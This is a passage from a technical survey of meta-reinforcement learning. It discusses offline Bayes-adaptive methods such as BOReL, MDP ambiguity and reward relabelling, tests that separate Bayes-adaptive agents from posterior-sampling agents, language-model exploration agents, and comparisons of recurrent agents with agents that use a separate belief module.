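Dorfman and colleagues call the second step state relabelling. It turns a stored transition $(s_t,a_t,r_{t+1},s_{t+1})$ into

$$\big((s_t,b_t),\;a_t,\;r_{t+1},\;(s_{t+1},b_{t+1})\big).$$

For the third step they used deep Q-learning (DQN) in a gridworld and soft actor-critic, the algorithm underneath PEARL, for continuous movements. Both estimate Q-values, and the optimal Q-values of the BAMDP satisfy the Bellman equation

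$$Q(s,b,a)=R^+(s,b,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb E\Big[\max_{a'}Q(s',b',a')\Big].$$

The belief $b'$ on the right includes the information from the latest step, whereas PEARL's critic evaluates the next state with the old $z$. An action that yields no immediate reward can therefore have a high Q-value if it leads to a belief from which the agent can collect a lot of reward.

For example, suppose a logged agent in the oracle bandit with ten pulls pulled the oracle first and got 0.7. With an exact belief, state relabelling gives each arm a probability of one tenth before the pull and makes arm 7 certain after it. The best continuation is then to pull arm 7 nine times for a reward of 45, so without discounting the critic's target is 45.7. Averaged over the ten possible target arms, it is 45.55, the exact Q-value of pulling the oracle first.

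The agent that pulled the oracle need not have used the answer, because the critic can learn the value of being certain about arm 7 from other recordings, in which an agent has already found arm 7 and keeps pulling it. Off-policy learning can thus combine the informative part of one recording with the high-reward part of another, and learn a strategy that appears in none of the recordings.

The critic trains on the rewards of the task that produced each recording, not on the averages $R^+$. As with RL², complete trajectories compensate for this, but only if the policy that chose the actions did not know the task. The logged agents violate that condition because each has learned its own task. Dorfman and colleagues analysed the problem this causes for the encoder, and in 2023 a different group described another problem it causes for the critic.

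State relabelling also works when the agent can collect its own data. On the gridworld, semicircle and half-cheetah tasks, the off-policy version of VariBAD needed far fewer interactions than the original and matched its final performance.

### When the recordings do not identify the task

Dorfman and colleagues illustrate the encoder's problem, which they call MDP ambiguity, with two tasks. The reward lies in a blue circle in one task and a yellow circle in the other, and each task's agent is recorded running to its circle and collecting the reward. These recordings fit two tasks with one reward each, but they fit equally well a single task with a reward in both circles, in which two agents happened to go different ways.

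The ambiguity prevents VariBAD's encoder from learning a useful belief. The decoder predicts rewards from the state and the latent task variable, and it can correctly predict every recorded reward by predicting a reward in both circles regardless of the latent variable. The KL term penalises any information in the latent variable, so the objective favours a belief that ignores the task. More recordings of the same kind would not remove the ambiguity.

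Formally, the data are ambiguous if one MDP, explored by two different policies, could have produced the recordings of two different tasks. *Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning* (Dorfman, Shenfeld and Tamar, 2021), the published version, gives a simple condition that rules this out. A state-action pair is identifying for two tasks if its reward or next-state probabilities differ between them. It overlaps if it appears with positive probability in both tasks' recordings. If every two tasks have at least one identifying state-action pair that overlaps, the data are identifiable, meaning not ambiguous. The yellow circle is identifying, but only one agent goes there. If the agent for the blue task also crossed it and received no reward, no single MDP could have produced both sets of recordings.

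The condition is easy to meet when the reward at every step depends on a target speed, because almost any movement identifies the task and every agent produces such movements. The same is true of a walking robot whose body shape varies, because the shape affects nearly every step. The condition is harder to meet when goals are sparse or when the dynamics differ in one small place, as in inserting a peg into a hole whose position varies.

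The condition is about probabilities, so it is easier to satisfy in theory than in a dataset. A full training log starts with near-random behaviour, during which an agent may well have reached another agent's goal. Dorfman and colleagues used full logs, and their encoder still failed on sparse goals, so such visits were presumably too rare to matter.

Ambiguity is specific to meta-learning from recorded data. Ordinary offline reinforcement learning has only one task to identify, and in online meta-reinforcement learning the agent's own policy visits the same places in different tasks. Ambiguity is also separate from the difficulty of finding sparse rewards, because here the logged agents have found the rewards and the belief about the task is still incorrect.

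### Two ways to repair the data

The general remedy is policy replaying. For each task, the data collector repeatedly picks one of the trained agents at random and records its trajectory in that task. The data for the blue task then also include unrewarded runs to the yellow circle.

The guarantee for policy replaying needs only that each agent's own recordings reach some state and action that distinguishes its task from each of the others. If an agent reaches such a point in its own task and again when it is run in another task, the two recordings overlap there. If it doesn't reach that point in the other task, its path must have diverged after an earlier state and action that occur in both, and that earlier point also distinguishes the tasks. Policy replaying requires running the agents again, which offline learning was meant to avoid, so Dorfman and colleagues present it as advice to people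 who are about to collect data.

Reward relabelling gets the same effect without new data. The trainer takes a trajectory from one task and replaces its rewards with those that another, randomly chosen task would have given for the same states and actions. If the tasks differ only in their rewards, this produces the same data as replaying the first agent in the second task. The trainer must also be able to compute the reward of every training task at any state. Dorfman and colleagues consider this a mild assumption because designers usually specify the reward themselves, but it is a restriction if a person or a sensor supplied the rewards.

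In the BOReL experiments, half of each joined trajectory came from the agent for another task, so a two-episode recording could show one run to the wrong place without reward and one to the right place with reward.

### Seven tests

| Domain | What differs between tasks | Training tasks | Ambiguity expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld, 5 by 5 | goal cell | 21 | yes |
| Semi-circle, point robot | goal position | 80 | yes |
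| Ant-Semi-circle, four-legged robot | goal position | 80 | yes |
| Half-cheetah | target speed | 100 | no |
| Reacher, from images | target position, dense reward | 50 | no |
| Wind | constant push on the robot | 40 | no |
| Escape-Room | position of the opening in a wall | 60 | yes |

The score was the average reward in the first two episodes of a new task (the first four in the gridworld, and only the first in Wind). In the gridworld, Dorfman and colleagues compared BOReL with exact posterior sampling. In the other domains they compared it with PEARL, which could train online and so was not limited by the recorded data. The published version adds a comparison with MBML, an offline method that also explores by posterior sampling, trained on the same data as BOReL.

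BOReL did significantly better than the posterior-sampling methods. On the semicircle, both the point robot and the ant searched along the arc in the first episode and ran straight to the goal in the second. In the Escape-Room, the robot ran into the wall, followed it until it found the opening, and went directly there in the next episode. These trajectories are stronger evidence of planned exploration than the scores, because a posterior-sampling agent would have run to one candidate place per episode.

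The Wind result is different because PEARL keeps its first guess about the task for a whole episode, and only that episode counts. Dorfman and colleagues expect that a PEARL that updated after every step would do as well as BOReL there, so Wind mainly measures how quickly an agent updates its belief.

Without the data repair, performance was poor in the four domains where the theory predicts ambiguity, but the repair made little difference in the other three. Plots of the decoder's predictions on the semicircle show why. With reward relabelling, the belief starts out spread over the arc and narrows to the goal as the robot searches. Without it, the belief settles on the first point of the arc that the robot reaches, whether or not there is a reward. This fits the original recordings, in which a robot that reached the arc had usually reached its goal.

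The ant experiment depended on a known reward function in a second way. The standard algorithm could not learn the sparse task, so Dorfman and colleagues collected the recordings with a dense reward that grew as the ant approached the goal. They replaced these rewards with sparse ones before training BOReL.

They also varied where the recorded agents started. The table gives the ant's average return and standard deviation over three random seeds. CQL (conservative Q-learning) lowers the estimated value of actions that are rare in the data.

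| Starting positions in the recordings | BOReL | BOReL with CQL |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform over a large region | 171.8 ± 7.0 | 176.0 ± 10.2 |
| Uniform, but none on the semicircle | 102.8 ± 32.7 | 116.6 ± 19.9 |
| One fixed position | 99.2 ± 27.4 | 112.4 ± 31.3 |

Varied starts added about 70 points. CQL added between 4 and 14, which is less than the spread between seeds and so may be noise. Nearly all the benefit of varied starts disappears when none of them lie on the semicircle, which suggests that the critic needs recorded movement near it. Even so, the agent trained on fixed-start recordings learned to search for the goal, although probably no recorded ant had travelled along the semicircle. This supports the idea that the critic can, within limits, join pieces of different recordings.

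### The critic's problem

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning with In-Distribution Online Adaptation*, give an example in which the critic learns values that are too high. In a bandit with as many tasks as arms, each arm gives a reward of 1 in its own task and 0 in all others. Each logged agent pulls only the arm rewarded in its task, so every recorded pull gives a reward of 1, and the critic learns that any arm is worth 1 at the start. With ten arms, however, the first arm chosen in a new task has only a one in ten chance of giving a reward. Over ten pulls, the total reward is 10 in the recorded data, while the best possible strategy in a new task averages 5.5.

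They call this the transition-reward distribution shift, and treat it as independent of MDP ambiguity. Even if an encoder separated the ten tasks perfectly, the critic would still be too optimistic about the first pull. The shift does not occur if the same policy collects the data in every task. Policy replaying meets this condition, so it fixes both problems.

Their own agent, IDAQ, works with unrepaired data. It explores by posterior sampling with a PEARL-style policy, but keeps an episode as evidence only if its return is high enough to resemble the recordings. In the bandit, it tries arms until one gives a reward and ignores the misses, because the encoder's training data contained none. IDAQ does not plan its exploration to gain information, and it also discards some of the information it collects. If it discards every miss, it may try the same wrong arm again, so it needs ten tries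 on average to find the right arm out of ten, compared with 5.5 for an agent that remembers its misses.

IDAQ nevertheless did far better on 50 families of robot-arm tasks from Meta-World. Its return averaged 0.73, on a scale where an expert's is 1. FOCAL, the method it builds on, got 0.53 when it had to explore for itself, and BOReL got 0.04. But the recordings came from scripted experts, and Wang, Zhang and colleagues ran BOReL without known reward functions, to match IDAQ, so it could not relabel the rewards in data that needed it. The result confirms how much BOReL relies on relabelled data, but leaves open how well it would do on Meta-World with relabelling.

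### Offline methods since BOReL

*Behavioral Exploration* (2025) reports that only a handful of works share BOReL's goal of learning to explore from offline data. It trains a single model on demonstrations to explore and adapt from its context. Because the model learns from demonstrations rather than returns, it does not plan to gather information in the sense of the Bellman equation above.

Most offline meta-reinforcement learning has moved to an easier setting, in which the agent receives a small dataset from the new task before it acts and so does not have to learn to explore. *Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Flow-Based Task Inference* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a recent example, FLORA. It replaces the Gaussian over the latent task variable $z$ with a more flexible distribution, built from a chain of invertible transformations. It also splits the Q-value into features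 that describe the dynamics and weights that describe the reward, and becomes more cautious about unfamiliar actions when returns fall. Its target uses the same $z$ for the next state as for the current one, so it does not plan to gather information. The paper's "belief" distribution describes uncertainty in the value features, not uncertainty about the task.

PLATO (Jeong and colleagues, October 2026) also keeps $z$ fixed, both in the critic and in its short imagined trajectories, and does not plan to gather information. It handles the influence of the recorded agents in the encoder, where one loss separates the latent values of different tasks and another reduces how much the latent variable reveals about which states and actions the recorded agent chose. This can stop the encoder from recognising a task by its agent's habits. In the two-circle example, however, those habits are almost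 the only difference between the recordings, so a better loss cannot fully replace the missing data.

Reward relabelling is also useful outside the offline setting. BOReL picks the new task for a trajectory at random. HFR, an online method from *Hindsight Foresight Relabeling for Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Wan, Peng and Gangwani, 2021), prefers tasks that the trajectory would help to identify, judged by the agent's return after it adapts using the trajectory. The paper gives the example of a robot in a square with four tasks, each with a goal in one corner and a penalty zone in the same quarter. A trajectory that hovers in the blue task's penalty zone has a return of −58 under that task and −20 under the other three. But it is most useful for identifying the blue task, for which it scores −756, against −931 or lower for the others. HFR outperformed random relabelling in the paper's experiments.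 HFR uses informativeness to select training data, but its agent, a version of PEARL, does not plan to gather information when it acts.

One recent method does plan for information, although it learns from recordings of a single task. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, start from the fact that limited recordings are compatible with many environments. Their agent, NEUBAY, trains an ensemble of models to predict rewards and next states. The models agree where data are plentiful and differ elsewhere, and together they stand in for the task distribution. A recurrent agent then practises in one randomly chosen model at a time, with no indication of which it is, and learns values that depend on the whole history $h$:

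$$Q(h_t,a_t)\leftarrow r_{t+1}+\gamma\,Q\big(h_{t+1},\pi(h_{t+1})\big).$$

This is close to RL²'s training loop, with learned models in place of real tasks. The agent's own policy chooses the imagined actions without access to the model, so the critic avoids the shift that IDAQ addresses. MDP ambiguity does not arise either, because all the recordings come from one environment.

In the simplest test, the recordings cover only one of two arms, which gives a reward with probability 0.5. NEUBAY produces an agent that briefly tries the unknown arm and then commits to the better one. The agent loses a little if the unknown arm is worse and gains a lot if it is better. Most offline methods penalise uncertain actions, and with a large enough penalty the agent never tries the unknown arm.

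Without such penalties, the estimated values of rarely recorded actions can become far too high. NEUBAY counters this by simulating 64 to 512 steps ahead in most cases, which reduces the weight of its estimate of the value of later steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, for example, that estimate has a weight of 95% after 5 steps and 8% after 256. On 33 standard datasets, NEUBAY performed about as well as the leading methods with penalties, and it set new best results on seven.

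However, such scores provide little information about exploration. *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Ni, Jain and colleagues, 2026) points out that offline benchmarks rarely measure whether a policy improves through interaction, and that most evidence of adaptation comes from bandit-like problems or small changes to existing tasks. It proposes testing agents over several consecutive episodes, in environments drawn from a distribution, and reporting the return of each episode. BOReL's tests in 2020 were already close to this.

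## How to tell Bayes-adaptive agents from posterior-sampling agents

PEARL and BOReL have much in common. Both have an encoder that outputs a Gaussian over a latent task variable, and both learn Q-values off-policy. Yet on the semicircle PEARL tries one target per episode, while BOReL sweeps along the arc. Four questions explain such differences better than a list of an agent's components:

1. Does the policy receive the whole belief (or the whole history), or one draw from the belief?
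2. Does training maximise return over the whole meta-episode, or return on a task that it treats as already fixed?
3. How accurate is the belief?
4. Does training reach the optimum of its objective?

The policy's input and the training objective limit how well an agent can explore. The accuracy of its belief and the success of training determine how close it gets to that limit.

The answer to the question about return depends on whether reward that the agent earns after learning something can count in favour of the action that taught it. This is possible even under objectives that exclude the first few episodes, as some do, because an informative early episode can raise the return of the later ones.

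| Agent | Policy's input | Objective | Belief | Result of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL² | memory of the whole history | return over the meta-episode | implicit in the hidden state | near-optimal on the 5 by 5 grid, exactly optimal in 0 of 20 runs |
| PEARL | one draw, held for an episode | return if the draw never changed | Gaussian whose width depends on the KL weight | even perfect training would not give a Bayes-optimal policy |
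| Humplik's agent | features of the belief network | return over the meta-episode | learned from true task descriptions | good on most tasks, but failed on the sparse half-cheetah without a bonus |
| VariBAD | mean and variance of the belief | return over the meta-episode | close to exact on the grid | exactly optimal on the grid in 4 of 20 runs |
| BOReL | mean and variance of the belief | return over the meta-episode, from recordings | wrong if the recordings are ambiguous | searched the arc once the data were repaired |

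The first two questions classify PEARL as a posterior sampler and the other four agents as Bayes-adaptive. RL² counts as Bayes-adaptive without an explicit belief because its memory covers the whole history. BOReL never acts during meta-training, but it is still Bayes-adaptive because its critic's target contains the updated belief.

Four of these five agents have a separate module that estimates the task, but one of those four is a posterior sampler. The fifth has no such module and is Bayes-adaptive. A separate task-estimation module is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for an agent to plan to gather information.

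### A black-box model that samples from its belief

An agent can also lack a belief module and still behave like posterior sampling. Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, introduced such an agent, the Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT). Its training repeats four steps:

1. The trainer draws a task $M$ from the training distribution.
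2. Some other method, such as random actions or an ordinary learning algorithm, interacts with $M$ and produces a dataset $D$.
3. The trainer picks a state $s$ and looks up the best action $a^*$ for that state in $M$.
4. The transformer learns to predict $a^*$ from $s$ and $D$, with the loss $-\log p(a^*\mid s,D)$, for every partial length of $D$.

DPT's weights stay fixed on a new task. The agent starts with an empty dataset, samples each action from the transformer's predicted distribution, and adds each episode to the dataset when it ends. DPT has no latent task variable or decoder, and it is never trained to maximize return.

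The loss is lowest when the transformer predicts the average of the tasks' best policies $\pi^*_M$, weighted by the belief $b$ given $D$. Ortega and colleagues derived the same mixture for a network that imitates experts, and in a bandit, sampling from it is exactly Thompson sampling. A perfectly trained DPT therefore never pulls the oracle, even if every training dataset is full of oracle pulls, because the oracle is not the label in any task. But if it is given a dataset in which the oracle gave a reward of 0.7, it picks arm 7 with certainty.

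### The equivalence theorem

Tasks with several steps per episode complicate the comparison, because posterior sampling keeps to one guess for a whole episode. DPT's dataset does not change during an episode, so in the chain of states with a reward at the left or right end, the mixture puts probability one half on each direction at every step, and the agent wanders.

Lee and colleagues fix this in their theory by giving the transformer an extra input: the states visited so far in the current episode and the actions taken there. In training, the best policy for the task labels these earlier states too. The optimal prediction at step $h$ then becomes

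$$p(a_h\mid s_{1:h},a_{1:h-1},D)=\frac{\sum_M b(M)\prod_{i\le h}\pi^*_M(a_i\mid s_i)}{\sum_M b(M)\prod_{i<h}\pi^*_M(a_i\mid s_i)}.$$

If the agent's first move on the chain is to the left, only the tasks in which left was the best move keep any weight, so the agent continues left. Each numerator equals the next step's denominator, so when the probabilities for a whole episode are multiplied together, everything cancels except

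$$\sum_M b(M)\prod_{i}\pi^*_M(a_i\mid s_i).$$

This is the probability that posterior sampling draws some task and then takes the same actions. The theorem therefore states that the two methods produce the same distribution over episodes for any dataset and any true task.

The proof needs several assumptions:

- The network fits the training distribution exactly.
- The training data cover all the cases that matter.
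- Posterior sampling uses the training distribution as its prior.
- The actions in the datasets depend only on what the data collector had observed, not on knowledge of the task.

Lee and colleagues call the last condition compliance. It is the condition that makes action probabilities cancel in RL²'s training. Any two compliant data-collection methods with the same coverage lead to the same trained model. *Transformers as Decision Makers* (2023) treats DPT as one case of imitating an expert algorithm, and likewise finds that the behaviour DPT learns to imitate does not depend on how the datasets were collected.

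Lee and colleagues ran DPT on multi-step tasks without the extra input, and they say that this version differs from true posterior sampling. The theorem covers their bandit experiments more directly. On bandits with five arms and 500 pulls, DPT lost about as little reward as UCB and Thompson sampling. In another experiment, a hidden linear relation connected the arms' rewards. The training datasets came from a Thompson sampler that did not use the relation, but DPT clearly outperformed this sampler and nearly matched LinUCB, which is given the relation. DPT had learned a better prior than the sampler that collected its data, so its advantage does not show that it planned its exploration.

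DPT also reached a higher return than RL² in a 10-by-10 dark room with a hidden goal. However, Lee and colleagues reported RL²'s return after four episodes, the number it had trained to adapt within, whereas DPT had 40 episodes, so the comparison is weak evidence about which explores better.

Supervised learning does not by itself lead to posterior sampling. The network that Duan and colleagues trained to copy the Gittins index is a counterexample, because the index chooses its arm without knowing the task. DPT's labels come from policies that know the task and so never need to gather information, and a model that imitates them never learns to do so.

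### An action that is best in no task

Posterior sampling with an exact belief never takes an action that is best in no task. A tester can therefore add such an action, make its outcome reveal which task the agent is in, and observe whether the agent takes it. The oracle bandit is a test of this kind, and the recurrent network of Wang and colleagues took the informative action.

An agent can pass some versions of this test without placing any value on information. In the version in *Learning to Optimize via Information-Directed Sampling*, one of $K$ ordinary arms gives a reward of 1 and the others give 0, while the revealing action gives $1/(2\theta)$, where $\theta$ is the index of the good arm. With ten arms, the revealing action gives about 0.146 on average and an ordinary arm only 0.1, so an agent that cares only about the next reward would also choose the revealing action. The same holds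 for any test with four or more arms. A stricter test gives the revealing action a lower average reward than an ordinary arm, as in the oracle bandit, where the averages are 0.55 and 1.4.

Even a pass on the stricter test does not prove that the agent plans ahead. Information-directed sampling, the method that Russo and Van Roy propose, picks the action, or random mix of actions, that minimises

$$\frac{(\text{expected loss on this step})^2}{\text{expected information about the best action}}.$$

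On the first pull of the oracle bandit, this ratio is about 6.0 ($4.45^2/3.32$) for the oracle and about 27.6 ($3.6^2/0.47$) for an ordinary arm, so the rule chooses the oracle and passes the test. But the ratio does not depend on the number of pulls left, so the rule also chooses the oracle when only one pull remains and the information is useless. A tester can detect this by varying the length of the meta-episode, if the agent knows the length and has trained on several lengths. A Bayes-optimal agent pulls the oracle when two or more pulls remain and an ordinary arm when only one remains.

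Passing the test therefore rules out posterior sampling over the tasks. If the result also depends on the horizon in the right way, that is good evidence of Bayes-adaptive behaviour.

A failed test is harder to interpret. VariBAD, RL² and Humplik's agent are all designed to be Bayes-adaptive, but they failed the treasure-and-mountain task because they had not learned the strategy during meta-training. An agent can also fail because its training objective covered only one short episode, or because its belief is wrong.

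Two further checks narrow down the cause. First, the tester can give the agent a history that already includes the revealing action. If the agent then goes straight to the target, it interprets the evidence correctly and the fault is in how it chooses actions. Second, the tester can compare the agent's choices over many runs with the exact belief. After four misses in the oracle bandit, a posterior sampler picks each of the six remaining arms in about one sixth of runs. A Bayes-adaptive agent that never discovered the oracle need not match these probabilities and may try the arms in a fixed order.

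### The case for posterior sampling

The Bayesian regret of posterior sampling is the reward it loses compared with an agent that knows the task, averaged over the task distribution. Osband, Van Roy and Russo (2013), in *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling*, proved that this regret grows at most in proportion to $S\sqrt{AH^3K}$, apart from logarithmic factors, over $K$ episodes of $H$ steps in tasks with $S$ states, $A$ actions and rewards between 0 and 1. The average loss per episode therefore shrinks towards zero as $K$ grows, and the result holds for any prior.

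The proof starts from a simple observation. At the start of an episode, the true task $M$ and the sampled task $M_k$ have the same distribution given everything observed so far, so the best achievable return is on average the same in both. If $\pi_k$ is the best policy for the sampled task and $V$ stands for expected return, then

$$\mathbb E\big[V^*_M-V^{\pi_k}_M\big]=\mathbb E\big[V^{\pi_k}_{M_k}-V^{\pi_k}_M\big].$$

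The left side is the regret, which involves the unknown best policy. The right side compares the same policy in two tasks, along the path the agent takes. If the two tasks differ on that path, the agent collects data that correct its belief; otherwise it loses nothing.

*Why is Posterior Sampling Better than Optimism for Reinforcement Learning?* (2016) tightened the bound to $\sqrt{SAH^3K}$ for a restricted class of priors. Goo and Hong (2026), in *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning*, proved the same rate for every prior, assuming an exact posterior and exact planning in the sampled task. Their setting also allows rewards and transitions to change from step to step within an episode, and no algorithm can guarantee a better rate over all priors in that setting. So on the hardest priors, even the Bayes-optimal policy improves on posterior sampling by at most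 constant and logarithmic factors in the long run.

These bounds are of little use for the short meta-episodes of meta-reinforcement learning. An agent's total regret cannot exceed $HK$, and $\sqrt{SAH^3K}$ is below this maximum only when $K$ exceeds $SAH$. In Duan and colleagues' random MDPs, $SAH$ is 500, so even ignoring constants the bound is uninformative for the first 500 episodes, and their tests ran for at most 100.

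The bounds also describe the hardest priors, and a particular task distribution can be much easier for an agent that plans. *Learning to Optimize via Information-Directed Sampling* gives an example with 1,024 components, one of which is active. An action chooses any group of components and earns 1 divided by the group's size if the active one is included. All groups have the same expected reward on the first step, so testing a large group doesn't lower it. Posterior sampling tests single components and may need up to 1,024 steps to find the active one, whereas halving the candidates each time takes ten.

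In many problems, however, the loss is small. In the oracle bandit, the gap is 13.55 points after ten pulls and stays the same with further pulls, so over 1,000 pulls it is about 0.3% of the total reward. When the promising actions are also informative, as with independent arms, there may be no revealing action for posterior sampling to miss.

Planning is much simpler in posterior sampling than in methods that approximate the Bayes-optimal solution. Posterior sampling was first called "Bayesian Dynamic Programming" in reinforcement learning, but Osband and colleagues dropped that name because the algorithm is neither Bayes-optimal nor a direct approximation of the Bayes-optimal policy.

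The guarantee holds on average over the prior, and *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) notes that the agent may still learn slowly on particular hard tasks. This matters less in meta-reinforcement learning, where the objective is itself an average over the task distribution. A wrong prior is a bigger problem. Lee and colleagues' bound for DPT grows by a factor of $C$ if some tasks are up to $C$ times as common in testing as in training.

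### Language models as samplers and planners

Arumugam and Griffiths (2025), in *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents*, implemented posterior sampling with three language-model calls. One maintains a written description of what the agent knows and how uncertain it is, another writes one plausible version of the task, and the third chooses actions as if that version were true. *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (2026) recommends this as a general design, arguing that the full Bayes-adaptive problem is intractable.

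The agent explored well in tasks where each guess is informative. On a combination lock with 720 possible codes and on the word game Wordle, it lost less reward than three other designs for language-model agents. But it had the weakness of posterior sampling. In Wordle it guessed only words that could still be the answer, so in one game it could test only two unknown letters at a time.

Arumugam and Griffiths then ran the revealing-action test with ten ordinary arms, and the posterior-sampling agent failed. A second agent updated its belief with the same model call but chose actions by information-directed sampling, using a model's estimates of each action's expected loss and information. It took the revealing action first and also did better on the combination lock. This is good evidence that the difference in results came from how the agents chose actions. But a greedy agent would also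 pass this version of the test, and the second agent looked only one step ahead, so its success does not show long-range planning.

The experiments also show that the agent depends heavily on an accurate belief. On a five-armed bandit, how much it explored depended on the sampling model's temperature, which controls how random the model's output is. Low temperatures led to nearly greedy choices. In RiverSwim, the agent must swim against a current along a chain of states to reach the main reward. Using OpenAI's o1-mini, it matched ordinary posterior sampling when the chain had three states but stopped improving when it had four. Its written belief kept some probability on impossible transitions, and the acting model often chose badly even when the sampled task was nearly right. The models were from 2024, and Arumugam and Griffiths expected stronger ones to remove such failures.

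*Beyond Markovian* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applied the Bayes-adaptive objective to reasoning. Its method, BARL, treats each candidate answer to a problem as a possible task. During training, BARL computes the value of a reasoning step by averaging the step's values under all candidates, weighted by the current belief. The policy reads the whole text so far, so BARL is Bayes-adaptive in its input and objective. But a model solving a mathematics problem receives no reward along the way, and has to infer from its own text whether an approach is working.

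Zhang and colleagues prove that a Bayes-adaptive policy can earn exponentially more reward than a policy that cannot react to feedback. In their example, a tree has four equally likely answers at its ends. A fixed policy finds the right one with probability one quarter, while an adaptive policy eliminates wrong answers until it reaches the right one. Posterior sampling would also find it by trying one answer after another, so the theorem does not distinguish Bayes-adaptive agents from posterior-sampling agents.

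BARL outperformed ordinary reinforcement learning on mathematics benchmarks with three small models, and used up to 50% fewer tokens than GRPO, a common training algorithm for reasoning. Zhang and colleagues found no strong correlation between how often a model reflected on its earlier steps and how well it performed. Counting reflections therefore cannot replace testing whether a model seeks information when it is worth the effort of getting it.

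## Whether a separate belief module earns more reward

An agent can seek information without a separate belief module, but one might help it learn a good policy faster or more reliably. Researchers have tested this since 2019, mostly by comparing returns on a few benchmarks, and the conclusion has changed more than once.

Early evidence favoured the belief module. Rakelly et al., Humplik et al. and Zintgraf et al. each compared their own agents with a recurrent agent trained only on reward, which mostly earned less on simulated locomotion. Designers of specialised methods in neighbouring fields reported similar results. A common explanation was that specialised methods have useful assumptions built in, such as that the task stays the same for a whole meta-episode, while a plain recurrent network has to learn them from data.

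### A better recurrent baseline

Ni, Eysenbach and Salakhutdinov (2022), in *Recurrent Model-Free RL Can Be a Strong Baseline for Many POMDPs*, suspected that earlier recurrent baselines were badly built. In a POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process), the agent sees only part of the state. Meta-reinforcement learning is a special case in which the hidden part is the task. Ni and colleagues compared the recurrent baselines from earlier research and found that almost no two were built the same way. Some networks received only the current observation, while others also received past actions and rewards. Training sequences ranged from 1 to 2,048 steps, and most of the agents learned on-policy.

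Their own agent has separate recurrent networks for the actor and the critic, and it learns off-policy with SAC or the related algorithm TD3. They also tuned the context length, the number of past steps in each training sequence. All of these choices affected performance. On the semicircle task, an agent whose actor and critic shared one recurrent network failed to learn, while an otherwise identical agent with two networks succeeded. The gradients of the two losses differed greatly in size, so the critic's gradient probably outweighed the actor's. For a simulated ant with hidden velocities, replacing TD3 with SAC raised the return from 311 to 2,124. The best context length depended on the task. On the half-cheetah with target speeds, 400 steps gave a return of −74.6 and 64 steps gave −85.2, but a walker that observed only its velocities did more than twice as well with 5 steps as with 64.

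With one configuration per benchmark, this agent matched or beat specialised methods in 18 of 21 environments. That count covers five kinds of partial observability, and only six of the environments are meta-reinforcement learning tasks. The other fifteen are eight robots with hidden positions or velocities, three tasks that score the worst case over physical conditions, two that test unfamiliar physical conditions and two with long-delayed rewards. Against VariBAD, the results were mixed:

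| Task | VariBAD version | Higher return |
|---|---|---|
| Semicircle, point robot | off-policy | recurrent agent |
| Wind, in a harder version | off-policy | recurrent agent |
| Half-cheetah, target speed | off-policy | about equal |
| Half-cheetah, forward or backward | on-policy | recurrent agent, by a wide margin |
| Ant, forward or backward | on-policy | VariBAD |
| Humanoid, target direction | on-policy | VariBAD |

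In the last three rows, the agents differ in their learning algorithm as well as in the belief module. Ni and colleagues attribute their agent's two losses to the algorithm, because off-policy methods tend to do worse than on-policy ones on the ant and the humanoid even when the agent knows the task. But then the large win on the half-cheetah may also come from the algorithm. The semicircle and Wind results are less affected by this problem because both agents learn off-policy there. On the semicircle, the agent also has to search. Ni and colleagues suggest that off-policy VariBAD suffers from stale task representations, which their agent avoids by training its memory and policy together.

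The recurrent agent often did better than an agent that received the hidden information directly. Knowing less cannot be an advantage, so Ni and colleagues attribute this to the settings, which they had tuned for the recurrent agent and reused for the informed one. Poor settings can apparently lower an agent's reward by more than full knowledge of the task raises it.

### Equal tuning and a different policy network

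Beck, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *Recurrent Hypernetworks are Surprisingly Strong in Meta-RL*, disputed that this showed recurrent agents to be competitive. Ni and colleagues had included only one specialised meta-RL method, VariBAD, and had taken its results or settings from the original papers. They gave their own agent extra tuning, including of choices they did not tune for VariBAD. The recurrent agent also won only one of the four locomotion tasks in the table, which Beck and colleagues consider the hard ones, and it tied one and lost two.

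In their own comparison, they gave the recurrent agent a hypernetwork, which is a network that outputs the weights of another network. In RL², the policy has fixed weights and receives the memory as an input. In a recurrent hypernetwork, the memory determines the policy's weights, and the policy then takes only the environment state as input. A policy with a single layer shows the difference. With state $s$ and memory $m$, the two versions compute

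$$\text{ordinary: } a=ws+vm+b,\qquad \text{hypernetwork: } a=w(m)\,s+b(m).$$

In the ordinary version, the history can shift the action but cannot change how the action depends on the state. In the hypernetwork version, the history can even reverse that dependence, which is useful if one task requires running forward and another backward. An ordinary network with more layers can approximate the same function, but it has to learn how to combine $m$ and $s$.

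A hypernetwork has a very large output. For a policy layer that connects 256 units to 128, as in these experiments, it must produce 32,896 weights and biases. Hypernetworks can also fail to train without careful initialisation. Beck and colleagues therefore start the last layer of the hypernetwork with zero weights and a non-zero bias, so that every history produces the same policy at first.

They compared six main agents:

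| Agent | How it learns to estimate the task | How its policy uses the memory |
|---|---|---|
| RNN (essentially RL²) | it does not | as its only input, which must also carry the current state |
| RNN+HN, the recurrent hypernetwork | it does not | memory sets the weights |
| TI Naive | from the given task description | mean and variance as inputs |
| TI | from a shorter description, learned by a policy that knows the task | mean and variance as inputs |
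| TI++HN | like TI, with extra training data | mean and variance set the weights, starting from those of the policy that knows the task |
| VI+HN | like VariBAD, by predicting the meta-episode | mean and variance set the weights |

Beck and colleagues tuned every agent the same way, trying five policy learning rates with three random seeds each. For most other settings they kept earlier defaults, which they say favour task inference. For TI and TI++HN, the samples used to train the policy that knows the task counted toward the same total number of samples. This took few samples, since 2.4% of the total was enough in the gridworld. They also tried further task-inference variants on one gridworld and on the walker, and kept the ones that did best there.

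The recurrent hypernetwork learned fastest and reached the highest return on all three gridworlds. The first was the 5 by 5 grid with a hidden goal from VariBAD's first test. In the second, the goal was visible only at the first step of each episode. Beck and colleagues designed this grid to favour task inference, because a loss on the task estimate directly trains the network to store the goal, whereas an agent trained on reward has to learn that storing it increases reward. In the third, the reward at every step depended on the distance to the goal.

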